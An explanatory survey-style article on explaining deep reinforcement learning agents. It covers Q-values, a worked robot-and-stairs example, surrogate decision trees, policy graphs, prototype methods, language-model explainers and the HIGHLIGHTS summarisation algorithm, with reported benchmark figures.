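# Explaining deep reinforcement learning agents to their users: outside assistants and built-in explanations

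## What a deep reinforcement learning agent is, and what there is to explain

Deep reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. "Deep" refers to the many-layered neural network that stores what the agent has learned. Such agents have beaten professional players at Go and Dota 2, solved a Rubik's cube with a robot hand and reduced the energy that data centres use. The agent receives a numerical reward after it acts, without being told which action is right, and the learning algorithm adjusts the network so that the agent collects more reward in future. The trained agent can make very good decisions, but nobody can read its reasons from the network because they are spread over thousands or millions of parameters.

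Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to make such agents understandable to the people who use, supervise or build them. Some leave the agent as it is and add an outside assistant, a separate program that watches or queries the agent and explains its choices. Others change the agent or its training so that the material for an explanation accumulates as the agent learns. The two groups disagree, among other things, on how much anyone can recover about an agent's aims after training.

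### States, actions, rewards and values

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process. At each time step the agent is in a state *s*, such as a position in a building or the current screen of a video game. It takes an action *a*, receives a reward *r* and moves to the next state *s′*. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. A policy can either fix a single action for each state or give each action a probability.

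The agent's task is to maximise its total reward over time, and most algorithms give later rewards less weight. They multiply a reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that takes 17, so the agent benefits from reaching the reward sooner. With γ = 0, the agent maximises only its next reward. The discount can also be interpreted as an assumption that the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step.

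A Q-value, written Q(*s*, *a*), is the agent's estimate of the total discounted reward that follows if it takes action *a* in state *s* and keeps to its policy afterwards. An agent that has good Q-values needs nothing else in order to act, since it can simply take the action with the highest one. The classic way to learn them is Q-learning, which starts from arbitrary guesses and corrects one guess after every step. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, writes the correction, known as a Bellman update, as

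Q(*s*, *a*) ← Q(*s*, *a*) + α [ *r* + γ max Q(*s′*, *a′*) − Q(*s*, *a*) ]

where the maximum runs over the actions *a′* open to the agent in the next state. The first two terms inside the bracket are the reward the agent has just received and the discounted value of the best thing it can do next. The bracket as a whole is the gap between that sum and the old guess, and the learning rate α, a small number, sets how much of the gap the update closes. For a fuller treatment, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) names the textbook by Sutton and Barto as the definitive reference.

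### A robot at a junction

*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the need for explanations with an agent that goes down around a wall when its user expected it to go up. The upward route looks shorter, but it runs close to some stairs. Adding numbers to this example lets us follow exactly what the agent has learned.

A robot stands at a junction and can go up or down. Each choice leads into a corridor where it can only go forward. If it goes up, it can reach its goal on step 3, for a reward of +10, but on step 2 it has a 0.1 chance of falling down the stairs, which gives a reward of -10 and ends the episode. If it goes down, it reaches the same goal on step 5 with no risk of falling. The discount factor is 0.9, and a reward on the first step counts in full.

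If the robot goes up, it gets past the stairs with probability 0.9 and collects 10 points after a two-step delay, which adds 0.9 × 0.81 × 10 = 7.29 to the value of going up. With probability 0.1 it loses 10 points after a one-step delay, which subtracts 0.1 × 0.9 × 10 = 0.90. So Q(up) = 7.29 − 0.90 = 6.39. Going down brings 10 points after a four-step delay, so Q(down) = 0.6561 × 10 ≈ 6.56. This is higher, so the robot goes down, and the user asks why it did not take the short way.

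"Because 6.56 is more than 6.39" is a correct answer, but a user cannot easily use it, as Alabdulkarim and colleagues observe of the same kind of reply. An answer that mentions the stairs would let the user update their understanding of the robot, or block off the stairs so that the robot can take the short way next time.

The stairs are only part of the reason for the robot's choice. With a discount factor of 0.8, going up would have a value of 4.96 and going down 4.10, so the robot would go up despite the risk of a fall. It would also go up at the original discount factor if the chance of a fall were below 9 in 100. The choice depends on the length of the corridors, the chance of a fall, the size of the penalty and the discount factor.

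### The families of learning algorithm

Most real tasks have far too many states for a table with one entry per state and action, so value-based deep methods replace the table with a neural network. In the best-known method, the Deep Q-Network (DQN), the network takes a state as input and outputs a Q-value for each available action. During training, DQN stores past steps in a replay buffer and samples from them. It then reduces the squared difference between the network's Q-value and the target *r* + γ max Q(*s′*, *a′*), which it computes with a separate "target" copy of the network. The agent must find the best of all the actions in each state, so the method suits tasks with a small set of discrete actions, as *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) points out.

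Policy-gradient methods train a network to output the probability of each action instead of learning Q-values. Training shifts probability towards actions that led to higher returns. The estimates behind these shifts are noisy, so actor-critic methods also learn a second function, the critic. The critic often estimates V(*s*), the return the agent can expect from state *s* under its current policy. The advantage of an action is Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*). For a robot that always goes down at the junction, V is 6.56 and Q for going up is 6.39, so the advantage of going up is −0.17. Two actor-critic algorithms recur in the literature on explanation. A2C (advantage actor-critic) learns a policy and V, while PPO (proximal policy optimization), in Murphy's classification, learns a policy and an advantage estimate. Because A2C does not learn Q-values, an explanation that compares going up (6.39) with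 going down (6.56) cannot take both numbers directly from an A2C agent.

In continuous control tasks, an action is a quantity, such as the force at a robot's joint, so there is no list of actions to compare. Soft actor-critic (SAC) handles these tasks with a policy network that outputs an action and a Q-network that can score it.

Model-based methods first learn a model of the environment, which gives the probability of each next state after each action and the reward that follows. They then use the model to plan a policy. Murphy says their appeal is that they need less experience, since value-based and policy-gradient methods may need many interactions to find a good policy. They are also useful for explanation, because a learned model of the two corridors would contain the 0.1 chance of a fall as a separate quantity.

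### Why an agent is harder to explain than a classifier

Much of the work on explaining neural networks was developed for classifiers, which take one input and return one label. A typical explanation marks the parts of the input that most affected the output. A saliency map, for instance, highlights the most influential pixels. Researchers have also applied these techniques to agents. *Why?* (2021) presents a visual tool called PolicyExplainer, which takes its technique from LIME, a method for explaining a classifier's single decisions. The paper tests whether a similar method works for sequences of decisions.

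Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, object that such explanations show what in the present situation drives an action but not what the agent expects the action to achieve. This omission matters little for a classifier, which labels a picture without planning further actions. An agent, however, often acts for the sake of a reward that comes only after many further actions. At the junction, a saliency map could accurately mark the opening of the upper corridor, but it could not mark the stairs, which would still be out of sight.

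The way an agent stores its expectations makes this worse. A Q-value combines every future reward, with its probability and its delay, into one number, and Alabdulkarim and colleagues note that this number is all the agent needs to act. The Bellman update shows how the detail is lost. Suppose a robot whose estimates are already correct, and whose learning rate is 0.1, goes up and falls. The update lowers the value of walking past the stairs from 7.10 to 5.39. The next time the robot goes up, the update at the junction uses that new figure and lowers Q(up) from 6.39 to 6.24. The fall has reduced the value the robot uses to decide by 0.15, but the new value contains no record of the fall. Even before the fall, Q(up) was the same as the Q-value of a corridor without stairs that gave a guaranteed 7.1 points on step 2.

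Agents also differ from classifiers in that their actions change what they see next. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* warns that this closed loop, and the difficulty of working out which earlier action led to a late reward, increase the number of measures for judging an explanation, and that these measures can conflict. Vouros (2023), in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adds that people often struggle to explain their own sequential skills. His example is tying shoelaces, which most adults can demonstrate but few can describe, so a designer cannot always copy a human explanation of the same task.

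### Kinds of explanation, and two tests of them

A local explanation covers one decision, such as why the robot moved down at a given step. A global explanation covers the agent's overall behaviour, for example that it avoids hazards unless the detour is long. Saulières adds an intermediate level, the explanation of one particular sequence of interactions.

The user at the junction wants to know why the robot went down *and not up*, which calls for something more specific than a local explanation. A contrastive explanation answers this kind of question by comparing the fact, what the agent did, with a foil, what the user had in mind. Alabdulkarim and colleagues observe that requests for explanations often take this form, and that users make them even when the agent has behaved perfectly, because good behaviour can still be unexpected.

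Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what produced the agent's behaviour. Suppose an assistant told the user that the robot dislikes dark corridors and that the upper one is dark. The user might be satisfied and would predict the robot correctly at this junction, but light did not affect either Q-value. Fidelity is a narrower measure that applies to surrogates, which are simpler models that imitate the agent's choices so that people can read them in its place. It is the share of cases in which the surrogate makes the same choice as the agent. The rule "always go down" has perfect fidelity at this junction but contains nothing about stairs. A high fidelity score is therefore evidence about the agent's behaviour and much weaker evidence about its reasons. Not every author separates the two ideas. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on auditing AI systems,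 describes the results of black-box audits as faithful to how a system would behave in practice, which concerns only behaviour.

### Who is asking

*Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2020) lists five audiences for explanations of machine learning: domain experts, people affected by the decisions, developers, executives and regulators. For an agent that acts in the world, the audiences that differ most are lay people, operators and developers.

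The lay person has no training in machine learning and no power to change the agent. A sentence about the stairs is enough if it fits what this person already believes. *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) stresses that an explanation can fail because the listener's picture of the situation differs from the agent's. A user who does not know that the building has stairs needs to learn that first. The paper also questions whether lists of relevant input features help people who know nothing about the underlying model and rely on common sense to understand the agent while it works. An expert inspecting the agent offline may find such lists useful.

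An operator supervises the agent and is responsible for the outcome. Vouros describes operators as people who must judge when to trust an agent, when to take over and when to give it further advice. The robot's operator needs to know how it will behave at junctions it has not encountered yet, and that its preference at this junction is slight. A developer wants to know whether the numbers are right. If the real chance of a fall is 0.01, then Q(up) should be 7.93, and a robot that still chooses to go down has a fault that the lay person's sentence about stairs would not reveal.

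### What an explainer may look at

The possible contents of an explanation depend on what its maker can see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes black-box access (sending inputs and reading outputs), grey-box access (some view of the inner workings), white-box access (everything inside the system, including its weights) and "outside-the-box" access (information about how developers built and deployed it). For reinforcement learning, slightly different categories are helpful.

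| What the explainer may use | What it yields for the robot | Auditing term |
|---|---|---|
| Logged behaviour | A list of past visits to the junction, on which the robot went down | No separate term |
| Queries on chosen states | The robot's choice at a junction with the stairs removed, or moved further off | Black-box |
| Q-values or action probabilities | 6.39 for up and 6.56 for down, or a high probability of going down | Grey-box |
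| The training record | Each fall, each arrival at the goal, and the reward that followed | Outside-the-box |
| The weights | The parameters of the network | White-box |

The rows are not strictly ordered. For example, someone who downloads a trained agent may have all its weights but no record of its training. The agent doesn't keep that record in a usable form either, because it needs only the finished policy to act.

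An outside assistant is strictly black-box if it uses only what the agent observes and does, which limits it to the first two rows. *ProtoX* (Ragodos and Lin, 2022) presents an explainer that learns by imitating an agent's recorded choices and needs no access to the agent or its environment. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) searches the states around a decision to find where the agent's action stays the same and which small changes would alter it, so it must be able to obtain the agent's action in those states. Assistants that read Q-values or probabilities still leave the agent unchanged, but they work only if the agent has such numbers and its owner is willing to share them.

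A gray-box design keeps an opaque main network but makes the agent expose more in the third row than it otherwise would, usually by using the fourth row during training. For instance, the robot could keep separate estimates for the goal (7.29) and the stairs (−0.90). A readable policy changes the last row by replacing the network's parameters with a form that a person can follow, such as a small decision tree with one branch for stairs.

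Authors use these labels in different ways. In the auditing papers, "grey-box" describes what an outsider may see of a finished system, whatever its design. "Post-hoc" normally means "produced after training, for an agent not designed to be explained", but Alabdulkarim and colleagues call their explanations post-hoc even though their method trains extra models alongside the agent. Heuillet and colleagues list keeping separate value estimates for separate rewards under "transparent algorithms", next to methods that build readable representations, while Saulières discusses it among ways to explain a single action. *The Mirror Agent Model* cautions that "interpretability" means different things in research on automated planning and in reinforcement learning, which borrowed the word from the rest of machine learning.

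Saulières, who reviews more than 250 papers and draws on 12 earlier surveys, finds no consensus on how to classify methods in the field. One of those surveys sorts methods by scope and by whether the explanation comes from the model itself or is produced after training, another by whether they explain input features, the learning process or long-term behaviour, and a third by a theory of causal explanation. Qing and colleagues reject categories borrowed from work on classifiers because those categories ignore rewards and policies. They instead sort methods by the part of the learning problem each one explains: the agent's model, the reward, the state or the task. Bekkemoen (2024), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning (XRL)*, proposes another scheme and links it to the questions that users and developers ask. Saulières classifies each method by what it explains and how.

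## The case for an outside assistant, and assistants that model the agent's behaviour

An outside assistant does not require anyone to simplify the agent's network, add outputs to it or retrain it, so the agent performs exactly as well with the assistant as without it. Researchers could instead train a readable model from the start, but Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) observe in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* that many avoid this because they do not want to sacrifice accuracy.

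An assistant that uses only states and actions also works the same way on a DQN agent, a PPO agent or a hand-written program. An owner who switches to another learning algorithm has to record the new agent's behaviour but doesn't have to redesign the assistant.

People outside the company that built an agent often have no alternative to watching what it does. In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) point out that auditors depend on developers to publish their models, data and design principles voluntarily. People who watch an agent readily credit it with purposes. When it picks up an onion in a cooking game, they assume that it means to put the onion in the pot. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues propose to state such guesses precisely and count how often they come true. Anyone with the same recordings can repeat the count, and the result does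 not depend on what the developer believes about the agent.

An outside explanation is also easy to replace. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues advise keeping full recordings, because both the questions and the people asking them may change. An operator and a lay person could then get different descriptions of the same behaviour without anyone retraining the agent.

The main objection is that a model fitted to behaviour may not match the process that produced it. Zhang and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations are not guaranteed to match that process, but reply that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to serve its purpose. People use rough mental models to explain pets, robots and each other, and these models still help them plan. The strength of this defence depends partly on how the assistant builds its model of the agent.

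### Decision trees that imitate the agent

A decision tree chooses an action by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to the features of a state. To build one as a surrogate for the agent, an assistant records the action the agent took in each of many states, then fits a tree that predicts those actions. A person can read the whole tree or only the decision path, which is the series of tests that leads to one decision.

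A tree may be able to represent much of what a network has learned. Zhang and colleagues cite the argument that deep networks often do better than other models because they are easier to train, not because they can represent more. An assistant that copies a finished network avoids the hardest part of the training.

The simplest version trains the tree only on states that the agent visits. When the tree acts by itself, one wrong action can take it to a state that the agent would have avoided, where it has no examples to imitate and is more likely to err again. DAgger, an imitation-learning algorithm that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, adds the missing examples over several rounds. In each round, the assistant fits a tree, lets it act, and records what the agent would do in each state the tree reaches. It adds these choices to the data for the next round. Zhang and colleagues build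 their surrogate this way. DAgger needs an agent that the assistant can query on new states, so a log of past behaviour is not enough.

VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in 2018, adds a weight for each state to this procedure. A wrong action can be disastrous in one state and almost harmless in another, and VIPER measures the difference with the agent's Q-values:

weight(*s*) = max Q(*s*, *a*) − min Q(*s*, *a*)

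VIPER then samples training states in proportion to their weight, so that a tree of limited size gets the important choices right. At the robot's junction the weight is 6.56 − 6.39 = 0.17. Suppose the robot also had a choice beside the stairs, between walking on (7.10) and turning into the stairwell (−10). The weight there would be 17.1, so VIPER would draw that state about 100 times as often. The tree would very probably keep the robot off the stairs, but it might send it the wrong way at the junction, where the wrong choice is worth only 0.17 less. This is sensible if the tree will act in the agent's place, but less useful for explanation, because the user wanted the choice at the junction explained. VIPER also needs Q-values or something similar, which a strictly black-box assistant does not have.

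Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) compare surrogates in *ReShap* and show how much the type of model and the task matter. They trained DQN, A2C and PPO agents on two Atari games, MsPacman and RoadRunner, and on LunarLander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft. They recorded 1,000 episodes per environment, fitted a decision tree, a linear regression and a logistic regression to each agent's choices, and then let the surrogates play.

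In MsPacman the trees earned almost the same return as the DQN and PPO agents. In RoadRunner they earned 98.9% of the DQN agent's return and 102.7% of the PPO agent's. Linear regression did badly. It outputs one number, which Qian and colleagues rounded to the index of the nearest action, and it earned almost nothing in RoadRunner, which has 18 actions. The A2C agents took a single action throughout both Atari games, so every surrogate copied them perfectly and the result is uninformative.

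The trees did less well in LunarLander. The tree that imitated the PPO agent kept 81.8% of its return. The tree that imitated the DQN agent agreed with the agent's choice of action in 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of its return. A logistic regression agreed with the same agent in fewer states, 73.0%, but earned 198.4% of its return. Qian and colleagues therefore treat return as the main measure of a surrogate and agreement as a secondary one. This order is doubtful for explanation, since a surrogate that earns almost twice as much as the agent must be behaving differently from it. Qian and colleagues attribute the linear surrogate's crashes to errors that accumulate over an episode. DAgger addresses this problem, but *ReShap* trains only on states that the agent visited.

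Readers can also understand a tree only if they understand its features. For the Atari games, *ReShap* uses a neural network to condense the screen into 16 numbers. One decision path for MsPacman leads to action 7 if feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. The steps are easy to follow, but nobody has worked out what the features mean. In LunarLander the features are quantities such as speed, angle and contact with the ground, so a reader can make sense of a rule of the same form.

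A tree for the robot could use plain features and still contain only the rule "always go down", which is correct at the junction but gives no reason. A tree can only test features that vary in its data, and stairs are always present at this junction. With recordings from many junctions, some without stairs, the tree might include a test for stairs. The user could then see that the robot takes the downward route when stairs are present, but the tree would still contain nothing about the chance of a fall or how bad a fall would be.

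### Policy graphs

A policy graph links states to actions, as a decision tree does, but also shows where those actions lead. The graph's nodes are situations, and its arrows are actions that take the agent from one situation to another, each with a probability. The approach goes back to a 2017 method by Hayes and Shah for explaining robot controllers.

To build a policy graph, a designer first writes a list of predicates, statements that are true or false of a state, such as "the robot is at the junction" or "the pot is full". All states that make the same predicates true become one node. The assistant then uses recordings of the agent to count how often each action leads from one node to another. If the agent visited node *s* 100 times, and on 80 of those visits took action *a* and arrived at node *s′*, the arrow from *s* to *s′* for that action has the probability P(*s′*, *a* | *s*) = 0.8.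 To answer questions such as "when do you do this?" and "what will you do when the pot is full?", the assistant can look up the answer in the graph and put it into a sentence template.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues object that such answers concern only the next step. In one of their examples, the explanation for a robot moving north is that it is south of a delivery area and carrying a part. This gives the condition for the action but not its purpose. People who ask why somebody put a pot of water on the stove usually want to know the purpose, such as cooking pasta.

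Their intention-aware version therefore adds desires, which are guesses by a human about what the agent might be trying to do. A desire consists of a set of nodes in which the agent could fulfil it and the action that would do so. In the video game Overcooked, where two agents cook and serve onion soup together, the desire to serve soup covers all nodes in which the agent is holding soup and facing the serving counter, and the action is "interact". The assistant then computes, for every node, the probability that the agent will go on to fulfil the desire:

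I(*s*) = Σ P(path) × P(desired action | last node of the path)

The sum runs over all paths from *s* to a node where the agent could fulfil the desire. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues call this probability the agent's intention. The user also chooses a threshold, such as 0.5, below which the assistant attributes no intention to the agent.

The assistant uses this quantity to answer three kinds of question. To answer "what do you intend to do?", it lists the desires whose probability is above the threshold. For "how?", it follows the arrows that lead to the highest values of I until it reaches a node where the agent can fulfil the desire. For "why this action?", it calculates how much the action is expected to raise I. In one Overcooked situation, an agent holds a dish beside a finished pot. The assistant answers that the agent intends to serve soup, with a probability of 0.82, and that it will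 do this by filling the dish, stepping right, stepping down and interacting with the counter. The probability rises to 0.89 and then 1.0 along the way.

The robot example shows what the method can and cannot recover. Suppose the recordings include some exploration, and the robot went up on one in ten visits to the junction. The desire is to reach the goal. The robot always gets there from the lower corridor, and gets there from the upper one with probability 0.9. At the junction, I is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. Going down raises it to 1, and going up lowers it to 0.9. If one of the predicates mentions a fall, the assistant can add that the robot fell on one in ten upward trips, which is close to what the user wanted to know.

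Now suppose the robot never went up during recording. The graph has no arrow for going up, so the assistant has no basis for answering "why not up?". Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues acknowledge this limit and think such questions need a causal model of actions and their effects, in addition to counts of what happened.

They tested the method on agents in five Overcooked kitchens, with graphs built from 1,500 episodes of up to 400 steps. They measured how much of the time the assistant can attribute an intention to the agent, and how likely the agent is to fulfil an attributed intention. A lower threshold raises the first figure and tends to lower the second. In the best case, a PPO agent had an attributed intention 77% of the time and fulfilled it with a probability of 91%. In a cramped kitchen with a single pot, agents that specialised in serving soup had an attributed intention only about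 15% of the time, because they appeared idle for most of the game. The 91% is an average of the graph's own probabilities, so its accuracy depends on the episodes used to build the graph.

One failure in these tests supports the case for outside auditing. In a kitchen with two separate halves, a PPO agent and a partner trained on human play scored about 102 points together, which looks respectable. But the policy graph showed that the PPO agent was never in a position to fulfil any of the listed desires. Its training had failed and its partner was doing all the work, which nobody could have seen from the joint score alone.

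The choice of predicates matters a lot. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested it by letting the graph choose the actions in place of the original agent. In another divided kitchen, where one agent depends on its partner to pass ingredients over the counter, this substitution cut the pair's score from 108 points to zero. Once the predicates included the partner's location, the graph did as well as the original agent. However, richer predicates split the recordings over more nodes, so each probability is based on fewer visits and the graph is harder to read.

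A designer can't just pick the graph with the most predictable actions, either. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues give the example of an agent that is rewarded for moving at a green traffic light and penalised for moving at a red one, when green is rare. A graph that merges green with yellow is more predictable than one that merges red with yellow, even though it hides the only state in which moving is rewarded.

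*A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) leaves less of this work to the designer. Its method, CAPS, takes at most 500 recorded steps and groups the states automatically. It scatters artificial states evenly among the real ones and trains a decision tree to separate the two. The regions where real states concentrate become the graph's nodes. Cutting the tree back merges nodes into fewer, larger ones, so users can choose how detailed the graph is. CAPS then labels each node with predicates that users have written.

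Liu and colleagues tested CAPS on PPO and DQN agents in five environments and report that its graphs were at least as accurate as those of two earlier methods. CAPS is not strictly black-box, because its grouping also uses the agent's value estimates and a measure of how undecided the agent is between actions. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues add that automatic boundaries can be arbitrary, like a line between "high" and "low" sugar that corresponds to nothing the reader recognises. The user-written labels in CAPS partly address this objection.

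### Prototypes from logged behaviour

Trees and predicates need named features, but many agents receive only pixels. ProtoX, the explainer by Ragodos and colleagues that learns from recorded choices, compares the current screen with a small set of past screens, called prototypes. In one example from Super Mario Bros., the agent jumps to the right in front of a pipe. ProtoX explains the jump by showing three earlier scenes in which the agent also jumped: at a pipe, at a hole, and to hit a brick above it.

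ProtoX first learns which screens are alike. It trains a network to place two screens close together if they occurred at nearly the same time and the agent took the same action in both, and further apart otherwise. This captures visual similarity, but some scenes, such as a pipe and a hole, call for the same response even though they look different. A second layer therefore adjusts the distances so that such scenes can move closer together, with a penalty that stops it from undoing the visual grouping.

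Each action has its own prototypes. ProtoX converts the distance between the current screen and each prototype into a similarity score, multiplies the score by a learned weight and adds up the results for each action. It predicts the action with the highest total. For the jump at the pipe, the total was 27.8. Because each total is a weighted sum, a user can see how much each prototype contributed to the prediction.

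Ragodos and colleagues trained ProtoX on 30,000 recorded choices by PPO agents in each of four games and tested it on 10,000 new ones. They compared it with VIPER and with an ordinary image network that imitates the agent without explaining it. They tested it separately on "flip points", where the agent has just changed its action. Successive screens in a video game are nearly identical and the agent often repeats its last action, so a model could score well over all states and still be wrong at the flip points, which most need explaining.

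| Game | ProtoX, all states | ProtoX, flip points | VIPER, all states | VIPER, flip points | Image network, all states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 95% | 84% | 45% | 44% | 95% |
| Seaquest | 96% | 87% | 31% | 24% | 98% |
| Super Mario Bros. 1-1 | 93% | 94% | not tested | not tested | 99% |
| Super Mario Bros. 8-3 | 95% | 89% | not tested | not tested | 99% |

Using prototypes lowered fidelity by about three percentage points on average compared with the image network. After ProtoX merged duplicates, it needed between 12 and 42 prototypes per game, few enough for a person to look through. The figures for VIPER deserve some caution because they come from the makers of a competing method, who had to extract features from the screen by hand since VIPER cannot use images. VIPER is also designed to sacrifice agreement in states where the choice matters little, so a plain count of agreement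 puts it at a disadvantage. Even so, its trees had thousands of nodes in these games, too many for anyone to read easily.

Ragodos and colleagues also trained a bad Mario agent that never jumps and always runs into the first enemy. ProtoX matched the moment before the collision with a scene from the start of the game, where there is nothing in the way. The sky affected the match more than any other part of that scene, so the researchers conclude that the agent pays attention only to the sky. But the match depends on ProtoX's own network, so the conclusion holds only if the agent's network responds to the same parts of the screen.

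Prototypes also do a poor job of explaining actions based on what the agent anticipates. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the agent learned to fire at enemies before they came into view, so some prototypes show it shooting at nothing. Only a user who already knows the game could make sense of them. Similarly, ProtoX would justify the robot's turn downwards with earlier pictures of it turning down at junctions, none of which would show the stairs.

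### Language models that describe the agent

Decision paths, graphs and prototypes all require some interpretation, and several assistants try to spare the reader this work by explaining the agent in ordinary language. In *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), an early example, Ehsan and colleagues collected the reasons people gave for their moves while playing the arcade game Frogger, then trained a neural network to produce similar explanations for a given game state and action. The explanations sound natural because they resemble what a person would have said after making the same move. However, they do not draw on the agent's own calculations, and the method needs a new collection of human explanations for each task.

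A large language model does not need this collection, since it can already write about most everyday tasks, but it can also invent a convincing reason for almost any action. Zhang and colleagues try to prevent this by giving the language model a surrogate for the agent, a decision tree that they fit to its behaviour with DAgger. When a user asks about a decision, the method extracts the path through the tree that leads to it, turns the tests on that path into text, and adds the text to a prompt with a description of the environment and some worked examples. The language model then has to explain the action in terms of those tests.

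Their main test is a simulated search-and-rescue mission in a building with 20 rooms. An engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims, who may be under the rubble. Zhang and colleagues wrote the agents by hand, so they knew each agent's true strategy. "Rescue" agents clear rubble and treat victims as soon as they find them, "search" agents explore every room first, and "fixed" agents follow a set route and ignore everything else. Some states are ambiguous because a search agent and a rescue agent would take the same action now but different ones at the next step.

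GPT-4 wrote explanations after being given the decision path, a sample of the agent's recorded states and actions, or neither. A human expert checked them, 20 for each type of state. The table shows the share that identified the agent's strategy correctly.

| States | With decision path | With recorded behaviour | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue agent, ambiguous states | 90% | 60% | 70% |
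| Search agent, ambiguous states | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed-route agent | 80% | 5% | 0% |

Without the path, GPT-4 treated the agent as a rescuer, even when the agent was ignoring visible rubble. A sample of the agent's behaviour did little to correct this. GPT-4's explanations described what a sensible rescue worker would do, so they were often right about the rescue agent and almost never right about the others. Giving GPT-4 recorded behaviour sometimes led to more false statements than giving it no information, apparently because its explanations were more cautious without information. GPT-4 is several generations old, and a newer model might infer more from the same recordings.

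GPT-4's correct predictions did not show that it understood the agent, either. Given recorded behaviour, it predicted the fixed-route agent's next move about six times in ten, because the agent moves in a simple north–south pattern, but it never identified why the agent was moving that way.

The decision path also has weaknesses. It contains only the tests behind the present action, so it is a poor guide to the next action when the agent is about to complete a goal. For rescue agents in that position, GPT-4 predicted the next action correctly only 40% of the time with the decision path, against 75% with recorded behaviour. It was also often wrong about a search agent's exact destination, even when it had the strategy right. In ambiguous states, it named the correct destination in 35% of cases. Zhang and colleagues note that the tree cannot take images as input and that the language model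 must already know something about the task.

The results also come from hand-written agents, so the explanations could be checked against the agents' actual rules. But a tree may copy such rules more easily than a neural network's policy, so the accuracy figures could be lower for a trained agent.

Readers cannot be relied on to catch the errors. Zhang and colleagues asked 29 participants to mark false or illogical statements in the explanations, and found no significant relation between the statements participants marked and those that were false. A user of the robot would have the same difficulty. A language model given only the facts that the robot turned down and that the building has stairs might well say that the robot was avoiding the stairs. That explanation would be right, but the user would read the same one if a fault in the robot's Q-values had made it turn down.

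Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, use language models to choose between explanation tools, because users often do not know which technique suits their question. One language model reads the question and selects a tool, and another explains the resulting charts in the terms of the user's field. Three more write, check and correct any code the tools need. One tool ranks the parts of the state that most affected an action, a second shows which rewards the agent predicts and when they should arrive, and others simulate what would have happened if the agent had behaved differently.

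Kim and colleagues tested the system on a SAC agent that controls two pumps to keep the water in two of four connected tanks at the right level. A user could ask why the agent does not behave more conservatively. The system turns "conservatively" into a number such as 0.3, so that each pump voltage moves only 30% of the way from its last value towards the one the agent chose. It then simulates the outcome. A user could also ask what a simple on-off controller would do instead. The language models then write that controller as a program and run it. Kim and colleagues found that far fewer attempts failed when one of the models was assigned to diagnose errors.

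The coordinator, running on GPT-4.1, chose the right type of tool for 97.5% of 90 sample questions when its prompt included a few examples, and for 96.6% without them. The smallest model tested managed 88.7% and 85.0%. The system needs more access than Zhang and colleagues' method: it uses the agent's policy network, and some of its tools also need a simulator or the code of the reward function. The 97.5% measures only how often a question reaches the right type of tool. Kim and colleagues assessed the written explanations only by discussing examples, and they give no figure for how often the explanations are true.

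## Assistants that show chosen moments or test what would change the agent's mind

The trees, graphs and language models in the previous section give the user an indirect account of the agent, which can misrepresent it. Other assistants show recordings of the agent itself, or alter what it observes or does and measure the effect. Researchers often call these methods black-box because they leave the agent's weights alone. But several of them read Q-values, and others need a simulator in which the agent can act many times, so someone who can only watch a finished product cannot use those.

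### Clips of important moments

A user could learn a lot by watching an agent for hours, but most of the recording would be uneventful. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, give the example of a self-driving car stuck in traffic for an hour. Their algorithm, which has the same name as the paper, selects a few short clips, much as sports scouts compile videos of a player. It scores each state that the agent passes through with the quantity that VIPER uses to find states where a wrong action is costly:

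importance(*s*) = max Q(*s*, *a*) − min Q(*s*, *a*)

HIGHLIGHTS runs the agent in simulation and keeps a ranked list of clips. Once the list is full, a clip of a higher-scoring state replaces the lowest-ranked clip. In Amir and Amir's tests on a version of Pac-Man, the algorithm ran 50 simulations and kept five clips of 40 steps each. Each clip included steps from before and after the important state, because a single frame is hard to interpret without context.

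To see how the ranking works, suppose a robot in a larger building can choose among three actions in each of four situations, and the summary has room for two clips.

| Situation, in order of occurrence | Q-values, best first | Best minus worst | Best minus second-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift door closing | 8.00, 3.00, 2.50 | 5.50 | 5.00 |
| Stairwell, first floor | 7.10, 6.39, −10.00 | 17.10 | 0.71 |
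| Stairwell, second floor | 6.80, 6.12, −10.00 | 16.80 | 0.68 |
| Junction | 6.56, 6.39, 5.90 | 0.66 | 0.17 |

HIGHLIGHTS would choose the two stairwells, although the second clip would add little to the first. Amir and Amir therefore also offer a variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which compares each new state only with the most similar state already in the summary. The second-floor stairwell, which scores 16.80, would then be compared with the first-floor one, which scores 17.10, and left out, so the lift would stay in the summary. The variant needs a measure of distance between states, such as the Euclidean distance between their features.

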